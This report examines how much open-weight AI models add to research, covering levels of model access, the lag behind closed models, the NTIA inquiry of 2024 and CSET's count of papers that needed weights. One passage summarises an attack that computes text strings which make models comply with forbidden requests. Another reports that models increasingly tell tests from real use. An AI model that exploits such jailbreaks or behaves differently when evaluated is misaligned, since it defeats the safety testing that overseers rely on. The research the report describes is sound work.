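# How much open-weight models advance AI research and development

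## Open weights, closed models and the ways a model can help research

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, inspect and change. Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama are among the best-known families. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on their developers' servers, and outsiders use them through a website or an API, a programming interface that accepts requests and returns answers. AI researchers use both kinds. It is hard to tell how much open-weight models add to AI research, because researchers could have done some of the same work with closed ones.

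### What a download contains

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as short fragments called tokens, turns them into numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training a computer adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to raise the probability of the token that really came next. When training ends, the developer has a very large file of weights and a fairly short program that uses them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened for download in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them in any one step, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

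A model also produces activations as it processes an input. These are the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations, overwrite them partway through and see how the output changes. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. An API customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Some developers have also sold fine-tuning through an API, but the customer only supplies the examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the new weights.

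Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model internally separates true statements from false ones, even when its answer is wrong. Through an API, she can ask the same question in many wordings and compare the replies. With the weights, she can feed in a list of true and false statements, save the activations at each layer, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds at, say, layer 20, she can shift the activations there from the "false" side to the "true" side and see whether the answer changes. This last step is an experiment on the model's internal mechanism, which she can't do with access only to text inputs and outputs.

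Holding a copy of a model also has practical advantages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026): no data goes back to the developer, the user pays only for computing power, and nobody else can alter or retire the model mid-project. Users with bad intentions get the same advantages and can train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot take a release back.

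### From closed to fully open

Few models are completely open or completely closed. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models, described openness as a spectrum in *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026). Most of the examples below come from that lecture.

| What the developer releases | What an outside researcher can do | Example in late 2026 |
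|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read whatever the developer publishes | Laboratories' internal models |
| Answers, to approved organisations | Test behaviour and use the model as a tool, once approved | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Answers, to any customer | Test behaviour and use the model as a tool | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Weights, under a licence with conditions | Run, inspect, fine-tune and keep the model, within the conditions | Kimi K3 |
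| Weights, under a permissive licence | The same for any purpose, including resale | GLM-5.2 |
| Weights and much of the training data | Also study part of what went into training | Nvidia's Nemotron models |
| Weights, training data and training code | Also trace behaviour back to the data, or repeat the training | Olmo 3 |

The levels describe access, and one model can be offered at two of them. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available to every customer, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

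Licences affect research less than the table might suggest. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million, and that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, requires a security review only above $10 billion. No university group will reach those thresholds. Acceptable-use policies, which Meta attaches to its Llama models, could in principle apply to a safety researcher who trains a model to misbehave on purpose, but courts have hardly tested any of these terms.

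The lack of training data is the greater obstacle for researchers, and few developers release it along with their weights. Exceptions include Olmo and a Swiss public consortium's national model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the formal definition of open source and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. When a headline calls a model "open", it nearly always means that only the weights are available.

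### Four ways a model helps research

People who argue about the research value of open models often have different uses in mind. Researchers can study a model, build a new system from it, or use it to do some of the research work, and other developers can copy its published recipe. (The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University divides the uses more finely.) These uses differ greatly in how much they require access to the weights.

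When researchers study the model itself, the access they need depends on the question. Measuring how often a model gives wrong medical advice requires only its answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the calculations inside it, requires activations and usually weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some interpretability and alignment work requires direct access to parameters, which an API does not provide. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI produced the framework with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and so has an interest in the matter. AISI, which has no models to promote, says much the same and counts some of its own Model Transparency team's work among the research that needs weights.

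Weights are close to indispensable for developing new methods and models. A group that wants to try a new training method, or adapt a model to a language its developer neglected, needs an existing model to start from, because training a capable one from scratch is far beyond most budgets. Researchers can do some of this work by fine-tuning through an API, but only with the methods the developer supports. They cannot change the architecture, merge two models or give the resulting model to another laboratory.

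Researchers who use a model as a tool have it write experiment code, grade answers, generate test data or run whole analyses. They need good output, which an API can provide. Some people choose open-weight models for the price. When AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks, one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those were the developers' own advertised prices, and a researcher who pays DeepSeek for answers is using an API like any other. Open weights affect her bill only indirectly, by letting rival hosts offer the same model and hold the price down.

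A developer can publish its training recipe, including the failures and the settings that worked, without releasing the model's weights, or release the weights without the recipe. Developers tend to release the two together, which makes them easy to confuse. When Meta released its OPT models in 2022, for example, it also published the training logbook, from which readers learned things that the weights alone would not have shown. Open weights let others check that a recipe produced the reported results, but, as Tse and colleagues concede, fully repeating the recipe also requires the data and the training code.

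### Counting only what openness adds

Counterfactual benefit means the research that happens because weights are open and would not have happened otherwise. For example, researchers might download Qwen3, ask it two thousand medical questions and report how often rewording a question changes the answer. Open weights would add nothing to that paper, because the researchers could have sent the same questions to a closed model's API and written much the same one. If they also traced the changed answers to particular layers, that part of the work would count, because an ordinary API doesn't give access to a model's layers.

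Cases in between are common. A study might have used questions from records that could not be sent outside a hospital, or API fees might have limited it to two hundred questions instead of two thousand. In such cases, open weights made part of the paper's contribution possible, but not all of it.

The estimated benefit also depends on which models one imagines removing. Most interpretability research outside the large laboratories would probably stop without any open-weight models, but if only the newest one were missing, most of those projects would continue with last year's. A government deciding about one release, or one country's releases, should use the smaller estimate, while general arguments for openness tend to give the larger one. The framework by Tse and colleagues shows how easily this comparison can be left out. It weighs openness against marginal risks, meaning the risks that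 a release adds to those already present. Yet it lists three research benefits (interpretability and alignment work, reproducibility, and cumulative progress) and compares only interpretability and alignment work with what an API allows.

### How far open models trail

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, measured how many days open-weight models are behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which tracks models over time on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score it reached 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon Ergo, the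 best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

These figures grow by one day each day until somebody releases better weights. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. There is no obvious trend in the flagship models. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag behind the best model in existence is longer.

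Other estimates of the lag are somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its composite index. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3, and it warns against applying the estimate to other skills.

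The gap in points depends heavily on the test. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its other composite, the Intelligence Index, with 60 per cent of it based on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model was 12 points, compared with 3 in an earlier version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still a week from release, scored 46. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

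Private questions probably explain part of the difference, since developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or not. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Amazon (2026) reported a similar pattern when it introduced Ergo. Kimi and Ergo beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company had kept out of training, Opus 5.5 solved 85 per cent and Ergo 65. Amazon's test ranks Ergo first among open models, and that result deserves suspicion, but Amazon had no reason to exaggerate a closed rival's lead.

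Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Of the eight entries for 2023 and 2024 in Lambert's timeline of key releases, four are Meta's Llama models, two are from the French company Mistral and two are from DeepSeek. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Ergo came out after that period, on 1 December. Fully open models come mostly from non-profit groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI.

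### Research with models and research on them

The gap is widest on the kind of work a research assistant would do. Terminal-Bench-Science asks models to carry out 70 scientific workflows on a computer, and a workflow counts as completed only if every check passes. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 63 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best model whose weights were then available, completed 13 per cent.

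This is consistent with a lag of three months because the closed models improved so quickly. In Amazon's runs of an early version of the same benchmark, GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026, solved 6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra solved 68 per cent. Kimi, at 36 per cent, falls between two generations of closed model that are only months apart. So a model that is a few months behind can still have half the success rate, which is what matters to a researcher who wants a model to run experiments or analyse data. She can rent the better model today, so an open release adds little to her work unless price, confidentiality or the need to modify the model rules out the API.

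Researchers who study how models work have less need for the best model. Lambert's list of key models for research includes Pythia, from 2023, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 2024, all far weaker than today's best. A mechanism found in one of them is still real after a stronger model appears, although it may not carry over to that model. Three months is also less time than most research projects take. People who build systems are somewhere in between. They can show that a new training method works on an old base model, but a finished system is limited by the model it is built on.

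The exception is behaviour that only the most capable models show. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes safety testing less reliable. To study what happens inside a model when it does this, researchers need its weights. If the behaviour appears first in closed models, only their developers and anyone they give access to the weights can study it this way until open-weight models show it too.

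## The US Commerce Department's inquiry of 2024 and the questions it left open

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of powerful AI models with widely available weights and to report back within 270 days. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy, ran the inquiry. On 26 February 2024 it opened a thirty-day comment period, and it received 332 comments. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

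The order confined the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. NTIA took this to mean at least ten billion parameters. The definition suits an inquiry into danger but covers research poorly, because researchers do much of their work on smaller models. NTIA acknowledged the problem, noting that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

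### What NTIA asked about research

The notice in the Federal Register (2024) contained nine groups of questions, one of them about benefits. In that group, the department asked what widely available weights offer compared with fully closed models, and how they could "enable or enhance scientific research" and the teaching of computer science. It also asked how the benefits change when a developer publishes the training data or source code as well.

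Some of the most useful questions for research were in other groups. One question was whether some forms of access, such as a web application, an API or a copy on the user's own machine, bring more benefit or risk than others. Another was who needs which components of a model to analyse, evaluate or certify it. NTIA wanted commenters to name specific evaluations and the components that each requires. Full answers would have shown what level of access each research task needs.

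But NTIA did not ask how large the research benefit is, or whether researchers have the computing power to use the weights they download. Commenters could answer an "in what ways" question with a few examples, and most of the answers NTIA later quoted consist of such examples.

### What it concluded, and on what evidence

NTIA discussed AI research most fully in four paragraphs of the chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*. It concluded that open weights help academics, non-profits and others who cannot afford to train a large model contribute more to AI research. More people can then check published results, try new algorithms, and study bias, memorisation and efficiency. NTIA added that some research may need deeper access than closed models offer.

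It then wrote that the net benefit to AI research "may be limited". Researchers also need computing power and training data, and developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback that closed developers learn from. According to the chapter, Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone, while planners of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme that gives researchers computing power, data and software, had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Meta was aiming for 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds.

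In its chapter on public safety, NTIA wrote that open weights let academics, non-profits and individuals without models of their own take part in safety research. Its example was Llama 2, which had helped researchers study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. NTIA noted that OpenAI, a closed developer, had introduced the method.

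Twelve of the fifteen endnotes to the research chapter's four paragraphs cite public comments. Some commenters had a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face, for instance, hosts open models, and Intel sells chips to run them. Most of the comments NTIA quoted give reasons or examples. GitHub named QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models on modest hardware by storing their weights in fewer bits. This is a good example because the method requires access to the weights. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, said open-weight models were central to developing five well-known benchmarks. That is weaker evidence, because one of the five, HELM, also scores closed models through their APIs.

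EleutherAI, the non-profit behind several early open models, quoted Google researchers who had studied how much of their training text language models memorise. In an early draft, the researchers wrote that the work would have been impossible without EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models and the Pile, the dataset used to train them. So even people with access to Google's own models needed open ones. But the example fits NTIA's inquiry poorly, because the GPT-Neo models have well under ten billion parameters, which puts them outside its scope, and the researchers credited the dataset as much as the weights.

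The notes also show that a single study can be fair evidence of both a risk and a benefit of open models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to compute strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, make a model comply. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. In its request for comments, NTIA cited this paper as evidence of a risk, since open models had helped people to attack closed ones. In the research chapter, it cited the paper to support the point that work on open models can produce findings about all models.

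This evidence shows that researchers have used open weights for work they could hardly have done otherwise. It doesn't show how much such work there is, or what share of research on open models would have gone ahead with a closed one. NTIA acknowledges this in two consecutive notes, which quote the same comment from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that more research was needed to determine what types of research open weights enable.

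### The marginal comparison

NTIA set out to count only marginal risks and benefits. NTIA gave three conditions for a benefit to qualify:

1. It must be different in size for models with open weights than for closed models.
2. It must be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, including smaller AI models.
3. It must come from models released in future, over and above what already released weights provide.

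NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that would restrict releases, since nobody can recall weights that are already public.

The researcher in the previous section trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Her study meets the first condition because an ordinary API would not give her the activations. It fails the second if a model with 7 billion parameters would work just as well, and the third if last year's weights would be enough. A study of a behaviour that first appears in the next large model could meet all three.

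NTIA conceded that existing evidence could hardly meet this demanding standard. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they can establish a baseline but cannot measure the effect of a release that has not happened. NTIA wrote that even with perfect forecasts of what future models can do, quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult". It declined to say whether one outweighed the other, overall or in any single area. It also left open whether open weights advance safety research more than they add risks of misuse.

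NTIA also applied the comparison more strictly to risks than to research. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it compared models with what people could already find on the internet, and concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave extra help. It did not make a similar comparison for any research project. The closest it came was an endnote citing two comments, one from the research institute RAND, on structured access, in which a developer gives outsiders deeper or safer access to a model without publishing the weights. The commenters thought this could deliver many of the benefits of open weights with less risk. That may be right, but for research it depends on what the developer allows, and NTIA didn't pursue the point.

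### Advice to collect evidence, and what to collect

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting them, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but also could not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. A ban would also have stopped researchers from gathering more evidence, since they learn about open models by using them.

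NTIA recommended three steps to the government. First, it should collect evidence through audits, its own research and support for outside research on both risks and benefits. Second, it should evaluate the evidence by comparing chosen indicators with thresholds fixed in advance. Third, it should restrict access or take other action once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

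The third step requires estimating benefits as well as risks, but almost every indicator NTIA proposed concerns capability or danger. The technical examples include a model's tendency to make things up, its racial bias, and the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings. The societal examples include how widely people have adopted a system and how easily they can obtain physical materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI. NTIA also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it.

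None of these would measure research benefit. The runway comes closest, because it shows how good a model researchers can download, but it doesn't show what they do with it. Adoption figures mix researchers with everyone else. NTIA wrote that officials should consider "benefit indicators" when weighing risks against benefits, but it did not name one.

The appendix shows that the scheme was lopsided. It works through one risk, that a model helps more people make a weapon, using two indicators with four levels each. The indicators are the training a person would need, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. A grid lists possible responses for each combination. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the listed response is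 for the government to consider restricting either the models or the materials. The grid doesn't account for what would be lost by restricting the models.

NTIA could have drawn up a similar grid for research, with one axis for the least access a project needs and the other for the oldest public model that would suffice. It had good reason to try, since it judged in its own report that the main benefits of openness would likely come from innovation and research.

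### CSET's and Carnegie's questions

Two other groups published lists of open questions in the same months. CSET issued an overview of open foundation models on 12 March 2024, about two weeks before NTIA stopped taking comments. It sorted the arguments by people's main concerns, beginning with research and innovation, and within each category separated benefits and risks from effects that could go either way. Two of the uncertainties about research were whether well-documented models help more than weights alone, and how far a lack of data and computing power cancels the benefit for smaller groups.

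It recommended that NTIA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, look into both. It also asked the central question more directly than NTIA had: how much do open models actually benefit AI research, and what specific types of research have they enabled that closed models have not?

CSET also listed possible harms to research. Customers who switch to free models stop paying the developers of closed models, who then have less reason to invest in expensive research. NTIA repeated this point, citing CSET's overview. Neither estimated the size of this loss, which any calculation of the net benefit would have to subtract.

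The second list came from a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held in Italy in April 2024. The eighteen signatories included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so people with opposing commercial interests agreed on the text. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) listed seven points of agreement and seventeen open questions. The first question was how much releasing weights affects a model's benefits and harms. They described the data on the special benefits of open release as anecdotal.

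They also expected the answer to change, because each new release may add less benefit or harm as open models become more numerous and more capable. They agreed that downloading a model does not guarantee a benefit, since people also need computing infrastructure, technical training and a model that works in their language. If a model costs too much to run, publishing its weights does little to broaden access.

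The three sources overlap, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent findings. NTIA drew on CSET's comment and overview, and Helen Toner of CSET signed the Carnegie paper. Still, they converge on a small set of questions about research, merged below.

1. **What do open weights enable?** Which kinds of research have people done with open weights that they could not have done with closed models? CSET asked this almost word for word, and NTIA's request asked for the ways in which open models help science.
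2. **For whom?** NTIA expected academics and non-profits to gain most, and Bateman and colleagues raised the case of low-income countries. An answer would show whether open weights bring new people into AI research or mainly help those already in it.
3. **At what level of access?** Which projects need only answers, and which need activations, weights, training data or code? NTIA's own view, for testing models, was that weights are necessary for most useful work but insufficient for the most thorough.
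4. **With how much compute?** How much processing power, data and skill must a group have before the weights are of use to it? CSET and NTIA both suspected that many groups fall short, but neither knew how many.
5. **Compared with what alternative?** The researcher might otherwise use an ordinary API, structured access or an older open model. For an academic group with a model of its own to share, the alternative to publishing the weights is to run an API, and CSET told NTIA that many lack the money and staff for it.

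The fifth question affects all the others. A project may need open weights if the alternative is an ordinary API, but not if the developer would let the researcher record activations on its servers. Surveying scientists only on whether open models were useful to them would leave this question out and probably produce a very large, nearly meaningless number.

### What governments have done since

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, six months after NTIA reported. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which has a section on encouraging open models. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, says open models are "essential for academic research" because academics often rely on a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the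 developer and says the government should create a "supportive environment" for open models.

This treats the first question as settled and obscures the third. As the previous section showed, few open-weight models come with their training data, so most releases give academics only part of what the White House thinks they need. The argument is still common in this general form, for instance in the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published during the debate over restrictions.

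Five actions follow in the plan:

- develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot;
- build a lasting organisation to run NAIRR;
- publish a new national plan for AI research and development;
- have NTIA bring people together to promote the use of open models in small and medium-sized businesses.

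The first three are a practical response to the fourth question. They are meant to supply researchers with compute, on the assumption that researchers lack it, which is reasonable given the figures NTIA had collected. None of the five requires anyone to find out how much research open weights make possible. The section changes NTIA's job from monitoring open models to encouraging businesses to adopt them.

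How the government distributes the compute may matter as much as the total. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, Nathan Lambert welcomed the plan but warned that a large pool spread across all of academia would leave too little in any one place to train a model. Small grants of computing time suit people who study existing models. But he argued that if nobody trains better fully open models, academics could end up with plenty of compute and only outdated models to use it on. Lambert builds such models and helped write his employer's submission to the White House, so he had an interest in how the compute is distributed. Still, studying models and training them do have different compute needs, and the word "compute" in the fourth question has to cover both.

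The White House did order measurements elsewhere in the plan. It told the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to study the effect of AI on jobs, and NIST to help measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as healthcare and farming. It asked NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI and the National Science Foundation are also to work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability, control and robustness. That programme may well produce research that depends on open weights, but nobody will know how much of it does unless someone keeps a record.

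Later official activity has addressed other subjects. In March 2026, NTIA linked its *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session* (2026) to the Action Plan, but the session was about AI in mobile networks. A renewed National AI Initiative Act could direct an agency to measure research benefit. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January 2026 hearing, describes the hearing as preparation for renewing the act.

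The EU's AI Act borrows part of the definition of open-source software, as Bateman and colleagues noted. That definition helps determine which models get lighter rules, but it doesn't measure their value to research. The UK's AI Security Institute has done the most to carry out one of NTIA's suggestions. It measured the policymaking runway by estimating how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks, but it did so to track a risk rather than a benefit to research.

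Neither NTIA's recommendations nor the Action Plan assigned an agency to answer most of these questions, including who gains from open weights, what level of access each kind of research needs, and how much of it could proceed through an API, structured access or older weights. An agency may have studied them without being told to. The government has promised to supply compute without first measuring how much is needed. The most direct attempt to answer any of the questions came from outside government. In 2025 CSET addressed the first one by counting research papers that had needed model weights.

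## A count of research papers that needed model weights

For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) manually reviewed several hundred papers and recorded how each had used its model. All three worked at CSET, which had told NTIA in 2024 that this kind of evidence was missing. They found seven kinds of work that an API either rules out or severely restricts. Their findings show what open weights enable much more fully than the examples NTIA had collected, but not how much research depends on open weights.

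### How they chose the papers

Miller and colleagues began with eight families of open language models: GPT-2 (2019); Llama 2, Falcon, Qwen and Mistral (2023); and Qwen1.5, Phi-3 and Llama 3 (early 2024). To qualify, a family had to be popular on Hugging Face and appear several times on its performance leaderboard. The researchers relaxed these rules for the two Qwen families to include more Chinese models.

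For each family, they searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named the family in the title or abstract and had at least two citations, then took the 100 most cited. Qwen had only 35 such papers, and Qwen1.5 and Phi-3 had 11 each, so the total came to 557, or 516 without duplicates.

The count included papers that used a model in ways that a closed model's website or API would not have allowed. It excluded papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it, which means sending it text and studying the answers. That left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. Each recorded use required a passage in the paper that proved it, so the count probably missed some uses but included few false ones.

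For comparison, the researchers looked at 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found that 129 had used those models. They separately found eight papers on older OpenAI models, for a total of 137.

### Seven uses that need weights

Fine-tuning was the most common use, in 67 per cent of the 258 papers. In most of these, researchers trained a model on new data to make it better at some task. A group at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other researchers developed new ways to fine-tune. A group at the University of Virginia and Princeton devised a simpler reward function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training, and used it to produce what they called the strongest 8-billion-parameter model of the time.

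In 27 per cent of the papers, researchers examined a model's weights, activations or other internal features. One group worked out how feed-forward layers, one of the main components of a language model, contribute to its prediction of the next word.

Compression was equally common, at 27 per cent. Compression means shrinking a model, or storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Nvidia's researchers removed parts of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained what was left to imitate the original. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed others of its size on common benchmarks, and Nvidia released its weights.

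"Modification", at 16 per cent, covers changes that fit no other category. For example, researchers at Meta changed how Llama 2 tracks word order, which, together with further training, let it handle much longer documents.

Continued pretraining (8 per cent) means giving a finished model more of the general training that produced it, on a large body of text. One group trained Llama 2 this way on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. The distinction between this and fine-tuning is vague, and Miller and colleagues mostly followed the papers' own terms.

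Another 8 per cent combined models or parts of them. For example, a team at Cairo University connected an image model trained on chest X-rays to a language model to help radiologists write reports.

Only three papers, about 1 per cent, measured how models run on particular hardware. In one, researchers compressed a version of Llama 3 that also handles images and tested it on a MacBook and a Xiaomi phone.

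The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers combined several uses. According to the study, five of the seven uses are impossible without weights. The other two are fine-tuning, the most common, and examination, the joint second most common. Some developers offer limited versions of both through an API. It is therefore hardest to tell whether a project needed weights in the largest category, fine-tuning. The Ohio State group could perhaps have run a reduced version of its chemistry study by sending the same data to OpenAI. The Virginia and Princeton group could not have done the same, because OpenAI doesn't let customers supply their own reward function for this kind of training.

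### Prefix-tuning and FlashAttention

Two of the papers introduced methods that many other researchers adopted. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) looked for a way to adapt a model to new tasks without storing a complete new copy of it for each one. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained a short series of vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model processes like extra words in front of the input. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words, and they act on every layer of the model.

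The prefix had about a thousandth as many parameters as the model. It worked about as well as fine-tuning all of GPT-2 for turning tables of data into sentences. It did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning for summarising news articles with BART, another open model. Li and Liang ran the table experiments on consumer-class graphics cards.

Training a prefix requires calculating how a small change in each of the prefix's numbers would affect the model's output, working backwards through every layer. This calculation needs the model's weights, which must already be trained because the method relies on what the model has learned. Li and Liang thought the method might also work on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. Their paper had more than 4,000 citations by the time of the CSET study.

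*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) has probably had more practical effect. Attention is the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this produces many tables of about a million scores each. A standard program writes each table to the graphics chip's large main memory and then reads it back, which leaves the chip idle much of the time. FlashAttention splits the calculation into blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory, then combines the results to get the same answer. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, it did slightly more arithmetic than the standard program but moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

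*FlashAttention-2* (2023) introduced a second version that ran about twice as fast as the first. Developers have since built the method into the major software for training and running models, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used it. This use is better evidence of the method's value than the paper's 2,000 citations, since people often cite work they don't use.

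FlashAttention probably didn't need open weights, though. The time a calculation like this takes depends on how many numbers the chip multiplies and moves around, and hardly at all on their values. Dao and colleagues timed whole training runs of GPT-2, and cut one from 9.5 days to 2.7. This required GPT-2's design but not its trained weights, so they could have done much the same work if OpenAI had published only the full design.

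Miller and colleagues counted a paper if its researchers could not have used a closed model through an API. Dao's group could not have, so its paper counts. But a project can be impossible through an API and still not need anyone's trained weights, as with Dao's paper and perhaps some of the others on training speed. The number of papers that needed weights is therefore probably somewhat below 258.

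### What researchers did with closed models

In all 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, researchers prompted the models and never fine-tuned them. Researchers can do a lot with prompts alone. One group used them to test the programming ability of 26 models, both open and closed. Another had GPT-4, a closed model, judge other models' answers and collected more than a million of its ratings and comments as training data, which can help people build new models.

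Even for prompting, the type of access mattered. One group had to test GPT-4's mathematical ability through the website because OpenAI did not yet offer them API access. They could not tell exactly which version they were testing, or adjust how random its answers were.

Miller and colleagues searched for papers that had used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and found eight, all on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In one, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and the first Llama on invented facts and found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. The fine-tuning took only 3,600 examples, well within OpenAI's limits. Eight papers from a targeted search can't show how common this kind of work is, but they show that researchers can get some interesting results about how models learn without access to the weights.

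The contrast between seven uses and one is also partly due to the method. The researchers removed papers that only prompted models from the open-model sample but kept them in the closed-model sample. People prompt open models too, but the researchers do not report how often.

### The fine-tuning service used as a yardstick

To decide whether a fine-tuning project needed weights, Miller and colleagues compared it with what OpenAI's API allowed, because OpenAI's service was more flexible than others. As of June 2025, a customer could choose among eight models and three training methods. The only settings Miller and colleagues listed were the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment), the number of passes through the data, and a multiplier for the size of the adjustments. During training, the customer could see how well the model was predicting the examples but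 not what was changing inside it.

OpenAI also limited the amount of fine-tuning data. While the study was under way, it lowered the maximum from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes, although customers could ask for more. The lower limit still allowed roughly half a billion characters of English, enough for a good deal of fine-tuning, so the limited choice of methods probably restricted many projects more.

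In the same period OpenAI added direct preference optimisation to its API. In this method, a model learns from pairs of answers in which people prefer one to the other. Many papers in the sample had used it on open models. Miller and colleagues still counted it as a use that needs weights, because the API had not offered it when the research was done. That was reasonable, but anyone applying the same test to newer papers would have to count some of them differently.

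Since then OpenAI has begun to close the service. Its guide, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, says the company is winding the platform down. In June 2026 the guide listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for this type of training. OpenAI has published the timetable:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there.
- On 2 July, it also barred customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
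- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training.
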